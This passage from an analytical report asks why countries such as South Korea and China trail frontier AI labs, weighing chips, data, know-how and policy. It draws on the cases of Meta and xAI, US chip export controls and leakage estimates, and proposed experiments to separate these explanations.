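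Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that 1,000 chips per team would not be enough to keep up with frontier models, and that companies and experts had agreed on the need to concentrate resources. He called it unrealistic to compete equally with the richest American companies. The aim is to come close to China's best models, including its open ones (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

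The data budget is about $600 million, the same order of magnitude as the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments in a year. The computing budget is much further from American levels. Even with equal private funding, the whole programme would total about $7 billion, or 14% of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing power in 2026.

The original competition will continue, with two finalists due in February. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that it will serve much purpose if the new programme succeeds, because companies and public bodies would choose the stronger model. Motif has not decided whether to apply. Lim said that the old programme let companies work as they liked in return for publishing their models, and that the new one is organised very differently.

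### Meta: many chips and a weak model

Meta had plenty of computing power and, for a while in 2024, the leading open-weight model. Its next generation, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 and disappointed. Neither of the two models Meta released was a reasoning model, although o1-preview had come out seven months earlier and DeepSeek had published its method in January. Meta never released the largest version, Behemoth. Llama 4 Maverick, the stronger of the two released models, used 17 billion parameters per token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens. The usual estimate puts its training at 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the figure for Motif 3.

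Meta then rebuilt its AI organisation. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals, some reportedly with pay packages worth more than $100 million. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points, compared with 57 for the leading models at the time and 18 for Llama 4 Maverick.

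Meta's case is good evidence that chips and money were not enough, and that new people and a new organisation made a difference, as Horowitz's theory predicts. Meta also said that its new methods could reach Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the computation, so the improvement did not come only from using more chips.

But several things changed at once. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, and a year of research on reasoning models was published. Meta also had some of the skill before its new laboratory produced anything. Khatri and colleagues did much of the ScaleRL study at Meta and published it in October 2025, six months before the company released a general-purpose reasoning model. Meta's problem may have been less a lack of knowledge than a failure to use what some of its researchers knew in its main product.

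Meta released Muse Spark 19 months after o1-preview appeared. The Indian company Sarvam had released the first reasoning models built on its own base model a month before Muse Spark, though they were far weaker.

### xAI: a new company at the frontier

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when OpenAI was more than seven years old. xAI released its first model that November. In 2024 it took 122 days to build a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and then doubled the centre's size. Grok 3, released in February 2025, five months after OpenAI's o1-preview, could reason step by step. Grok 4, trained with far more reinforcement learning, followed in July 2025 and briefly led Artificial Analysis' index.

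xAI reached the frontier a little over two years after it was founded. This counts against the idea that only long-established organisations can do so. It is weaker evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge, because the founding team included researchers with experience from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. xAI had both experienced people and an enormous number of chips from early on, so its rise cannot show which mattered more.

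By July 2026, none of the three best models on the same index came from xAI, even though the company and its parent, SpaceX, had enough chips to rent some to Anthropic. Computing power had helped xAI catch up quickly but did not keep it in the lead.

### Differences within a country

The best and worst Korean entries were 16 points apart, and so were Motif and the world's leading model that month. Factors that apply equally to all of South Korea, such as its laws, its language or its distance from California, cannot explain any of the first gap, so it would be rash to attribute all of the second gap to them.

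A country's standing depends on its best laboratory, and a country with more laboratories has more chances of a very good one. The four Korean scores average 37.5, with a standard deviation of about 7. If laboratories' scores followed a bell curve with that average and spread, the best of four would score about 45 on average and the best of 40 about 52. Ten times as many laboratories of the same quality would close nearly half of the gap to the frontier. Four scores are far too few to trust the exact numbers. More laboratories would also need more chips, staff and investors, so the number of laboratories depends partly on the factors in the other explanations.

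Having many laboratories also protects a country from the failure of any one of them. When Llama 4 disappointed, the United States stayed at the frontier because it still had OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and Meta could hire from them to recover. Motif had no such group at home to recruit from. If its 14 developers left or its next model failed, South Korea's best score in the August comparison would fall from 47 to 42, the score of Upstage's commercial model, even though the country's chips, laws and access to research had not changed.

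## Tests that could separate the explanations

The Korean teams differed in computing power, time and ambition, so their scores cannot show how much each mattered. Comparing countries is even harder, because there are few of them and those with one advantage tend to have others.

### Why correlations prove little

| | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power | 72% | About 10% | 18% for all other countries combined |
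| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | $4.5 billion (Britain) |
| Junior researcher's pay at a leading laboratory | About $350,000 | $100,000 to $200,000 | – |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 5 (South Korea) |
| Best Intelligence Index score, spring 2026 | 57 | 50 | 32 (South Korea) |

The United States comes first in every row, so chips, money, pay or experience could each explain its lead in the last row. Counting chips differently does not separate these explanations. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. That figure halves China's share but leaves the United States far ahead.

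When two causes rise together, separating their effects statistically takes many more cases. If their correlation is r, an equally precise estimate of each effect takes 1/(1 − r²) times as many countries as it would if the causes were uncorrelated. At r = 0.95, that is about ten times as many. Only about eight countries have released a reasoning model of their own, so it would take about 80 to match the precision that eight would give if the causes were uncorrelated.

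The causes also affect one another. Teams with more chips can practise more, so adjusting for experience would hide part of the effect of chips. A laboratory with a strong model finds it easier to raise money, hire people and rent more chips.

### What each explanation predicts

A better test changes one factor and holds the others constant. The table shows what should happen to a follower country after each of five such changes if the explanation in the left column is the main one.

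| Main obstacle | Scarcer chips | A grant of chips | Publication of a full recipe | Loss of access to frontier models' outputs | Arrival of a trained team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details | Little change | Slow gain, as teams find the details by experiment | Quick gain wherever there are enough chips | Little change | Quick gain, even from one well-informed recruit |
| Computing power | Longer lag once old chips run short | Gain within one or two training runs | Little gain | Somewhat longer lag, because distillation saves computing power | Little gain without more chips |
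| Data | Little change | Little gain | Little gain unless it includes tasks and graders | Longer lag, mostly in work that programs cannot check | Gain only after the team rebuilds its tasks |
| Organisation and know-how | Slowly growing lag, as teams get less practice | Idle chips and failed runs at first | Gain only for experienced teams | Small loss for experienced teams, large loss for others | Large gain, and a loss for the team's old laboratory |
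| Time lag | One-off delay | Earlier arrival, but countries without a grant soon follow | Earlier arrival | One-off delay | Earlier arrival, but similar laboratories soon follow |
| National choice | No change | Use of the chips for other work | No new attempts | New attempts, because relying on others is riskier | No frontier model, and the team may leave |

When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method, companies with thousands of spare machines caught up first, as the computing explanation predicts. Motif produced a strong model within months of South Korea's chip grants, but the ministry had selected the teams, so they were not typical of the country's laboratories.

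One weakness of the table is that a laboratory may need several things at once. Suppose its results depend on whichever is scarcer, chips or skill, and it has 3 units of each. Raising only one of them to 8 leaves its results at 3, while raising both takes its results to 8. Someone who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters, so a good test also has to try combinations.

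### Chip export controls as a natural experiment

American export controls come closest to changing only one factor. They restrict the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy but leave laboratories in South Korea, France and Canada largely free to buy what they can afford. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the first round, which stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China.

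| Date | Change | What Chinese laboratories could still use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on the A100 and faster chips | The A800 and H800, which have slower connections between chips |
| October and November 2023 | Ban on the A800 and H800; licences for Chinese companies' foreign branches | The H20, with about 15% of an H200's arithmetic speed, and rented chips |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Chinese, smuggled and rented chips |
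| January 2026 | Case-by-case decisions on the H200 instead of presumed refusal | The H200, if Washington approves the sale |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies | Chinese and smuggled chips, and small rentals |

The chip details come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, dates the requirement for foreign branches to 17 November 2023 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains the January 2026 loosening. The table simplifies the H20's history. The United States lifted its restriction in July 2025, and China then limited imports itself.

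Chinese laboratories stayed six to nine months behind under these controls, measured at the four fixed levels of capability in the section on time lags. China also remained ahead of every country that could buy chips freely. At first sight, this is evidence against computing power being the main obstacle.

However, these lags have almost no baseline. The controls began eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is little record of how far comparable Chinese models trailed before the controls. Without them, China might have caught up.

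### Why the past controls are a weak test

The first round of export controls did not reduce China's legal chip purchases, because the A800 and H800 were almost as fast as the chips they replaced. By ChinaTalk's figures, China bought the equivalent of about 63,000 H100s in the two years before the controls and about 155,000 in the year after. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* blames the way BIS wrote the rule, which relied on limiting the speed of connections between chips. Manufacturers could understate that speed or let buyers adjust it later. BIS had also underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

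Stockpiles delayed the effect of the second round of export controls. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023, and released R1 fifteen months after sales ended. A ban can therefore take more than a year to affect new models.

ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China shows how much lay outside the controls or got past them.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
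|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases make up only about a sixth of the total. A second ChinaTalk article also arrives at about 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing power China's AI services need instead of counting chips. The agreement is encouraging, but its author accepts that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

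Rented chips are the largest source. American regulators had not treated cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, so Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. ChinaTalk doubts that they could use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances.

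Chip smuggling into China grew as the controls tightened. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Both figures are very uncertain because the researchers think between 10% and 80% of the trade has been discovered. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the highest recent figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. By comparison, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the AI capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus at up to 0.29 gigawatts.

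C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three likely routes for restricted chips, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

Chinese-made chips have replaced part of the lost supply, though it is unclear whether they perform as well as their specifications suggest. They may replace less in future. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

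Given all these sources, the controls may never have changed China's relative position much. In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively guessed that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese laboratories had stayed about the same. If so, the computing explanation also predicts a steady lag, so observing one is not evidence against it.

### The rule on remote use of chips

The rule of 19 November 2026 could be a much stronger test because it targets rented chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

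According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units (1,979 × 8), so the limit is about 760 H100s for one data centre or a group of linked ones.

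The limit allows enough chips to repeat R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, but too few to pre-train its base model quickly. Motif's 768 B200s would be more than double the limit. Data centres that already supplied more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the computing power installed in the United States with the amount available to Chinese companies. It estimates that strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold, if Washington also stopped smuggling and H200 sales. If China's lag did not grow after such a change, computing power could hardly be the main obstacle. But Rhodium Group expects a less consistent policy, which would again make the result hard to interpret.

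In November 2026, sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to computing power abroad. This suggests that rented chips matter for developing models, despite ChinaTalk's doubts.

By a rough calculation, the longer interval between releases would raise the average lag from about five months to about eight. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier when Moonshot published its parameters. A company's newest model is three months old on average with a major release every six months, and six months old with a release every 12 months. Adding these ages to the two-month lag gives the two averages, assuming each new model is just as close to the frontier when it comes out. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure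 of up to nine months.

The sources are anonymous, and a slower pace could have other causes. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot's next model would be much larger than Kimi K3. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. Restrictions on distillation had also tightened shortly before the rule.

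Researchers could still separate the effects of losing chips from those of losing distillation by comparing companies. The rule should slow the companies that rented the most chips abroad, while limits on distillation should slow those that trained most on American models' outputs. Researchers could also compare subjects. A shortage of chips should slow progress in all of them, but a loss of distillation should do little harm in competition mathematics, because it has free tasks and simple graders.

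Companies will also adapt, which will make the rule's effect look smaller. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If that is true, companies will respond to scarcer chips partly by improving their methods.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. Singapore's national programme adapts free models and needs few chips, so if Singapore is absent from the frontier by choice, the rule should make little difference to its models.

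Laboratories elsewhere might benefit from lower chip rental prices. In November, data centres in Asia were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour, 7% less than at the end of October. If prices fall much further and French or Korean laboratories do not get better at reproducing frontier results, a shortage of chips was probably not what held them back.

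### Studies that nobody has run

Three kinds of study would give clearer answers than export controls. The table lists results that would count against each explanation.

| Explanation | Trial with equal resources | Staff moves | Lags at fixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details | Teams with only a paper match teams with the full recipe | Recruits who know a leader's recipe make no difference | Lags stay the same after a full recipe appears |
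| Computing power | Ten times the GPU-hours brings no better result | Laboratories catch up after hiring, without more chips | China's lag stays the same although its chip supply has clearly fallen |
| Data | Teams that make their own tasks match teams that receive good ones | New arrivals do just as well without their old tasks | Lags are no longer where tasks and graders are scarce |
| Organisation and know-how | First-time teams match experienced ones | Whole teams move and neither laboratory's progress changes | New laboratories reach each level as fast as old ones |
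| Time lag | First-time teams trail by just as much when the trial is repeated years later | Only laboratories that hire from leaders catch up | Lags grow, or countries stop reaching new levels |
| National choice | Funded teams try hard and still fall short | A team arrives with money and a mandate to compete, and fails | Countries that set out to compete lag as far behind as those that did not |

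### A trial with equal resources

In the trial, organisers would give teams in several countries the same base model and training tasks, then test the resulting models on unpublished questions. If the base model's training data were public, as with Apertus, the organisers could check the data for similar questions.

Suppose 20 teams take part, half of them with experience of large training runs. The organisers randomly assign each team either 4,000 or 40,000 GPU-hours and, in a separate draw, either only a published paper or the full code and settings, with advice from the people who wrote them. Chips and knowledge usually go together, so assigning them separately would let the organisers test whether having both helps more than their separate effects would suggest. The experiment would use 440,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.3 million of computing at $3 an hour, which is close to the cost of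 the ScaleRL study.

A later round could test the role of data by asking half the teams to make their own tasks. All the teams should have the same AI agents, or the trial would partly measure which teams could afford the best ones.

A test with twenty teams could detect only large effects. If the success rates of teams with the same resources had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, comparing ten teams with ten others would reliably detect a difference of about 7 points. That is enough to detect an effect as large as that of the rounding fix in one of ScaleRL's experiments, which raised the ceiling by 9 points, but many useful details add less than 7.

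Researchers cannot randomly assign experience or nationality, so if the experienced teams did better, the reason might be that they had attracted more capable people. A trial of this size would also provide little evidence about the longest agent runs at the frontier, where unwritten know-how may matter most.

### Staff moves

Researchers could collect cases in which people who had worked on large reinforcement learning runs moved to a follower laboratory, and compare the change in that laboratory's lag with the change at similar laboratories that made no such hire. If the hiring laboratory's lag fell from ten months to six while the others' fell from nine to eight, the estimated effect of the hire would be a reduction of three months (4 − 1).

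The main difficulty is that laboratories often hire when they also have new money and chips, as Meta did in 2025. Researchers' moves prompted by outside events, such as a laboratory closing or a refused visa, would be better evidence because the new employer's plans did not cause them.

The number of people who must join a lab before its results improve helps distinguish missing details from know-how. One person can pass on a clipping value or a data filter, and the benefit should appear in the next training run. If results improve only when a whole team arrives, the important knowledge probably lies in how its members work together.

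### Lags at fixed levels

Governments and research groups could start tracking each country's lag at fixed levels now, with levels chosen in advance and private test questions.

China's lags at the four levels measured so far have a standard deviation of 1.3 months. At its recent pace, the frontier reaches about four new levels of similar size each year. Comparing four lags from before the remote-access rule with four from after it would reliably detect a change of about three months.

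That is about the increase implied by Moonshot's forecast, but the true effect could be smaller. Gan assumes that doubling the pace of research takes four times the computing power. Under that assumption, in the gap-closing model from the section on time lags, halving China's supply would lengthen a four-month lag to only about five months. One year of data would probably be too little to detect that change. Tracking each Chinese company separately would help, because some rent far more of their chips abroad than others.
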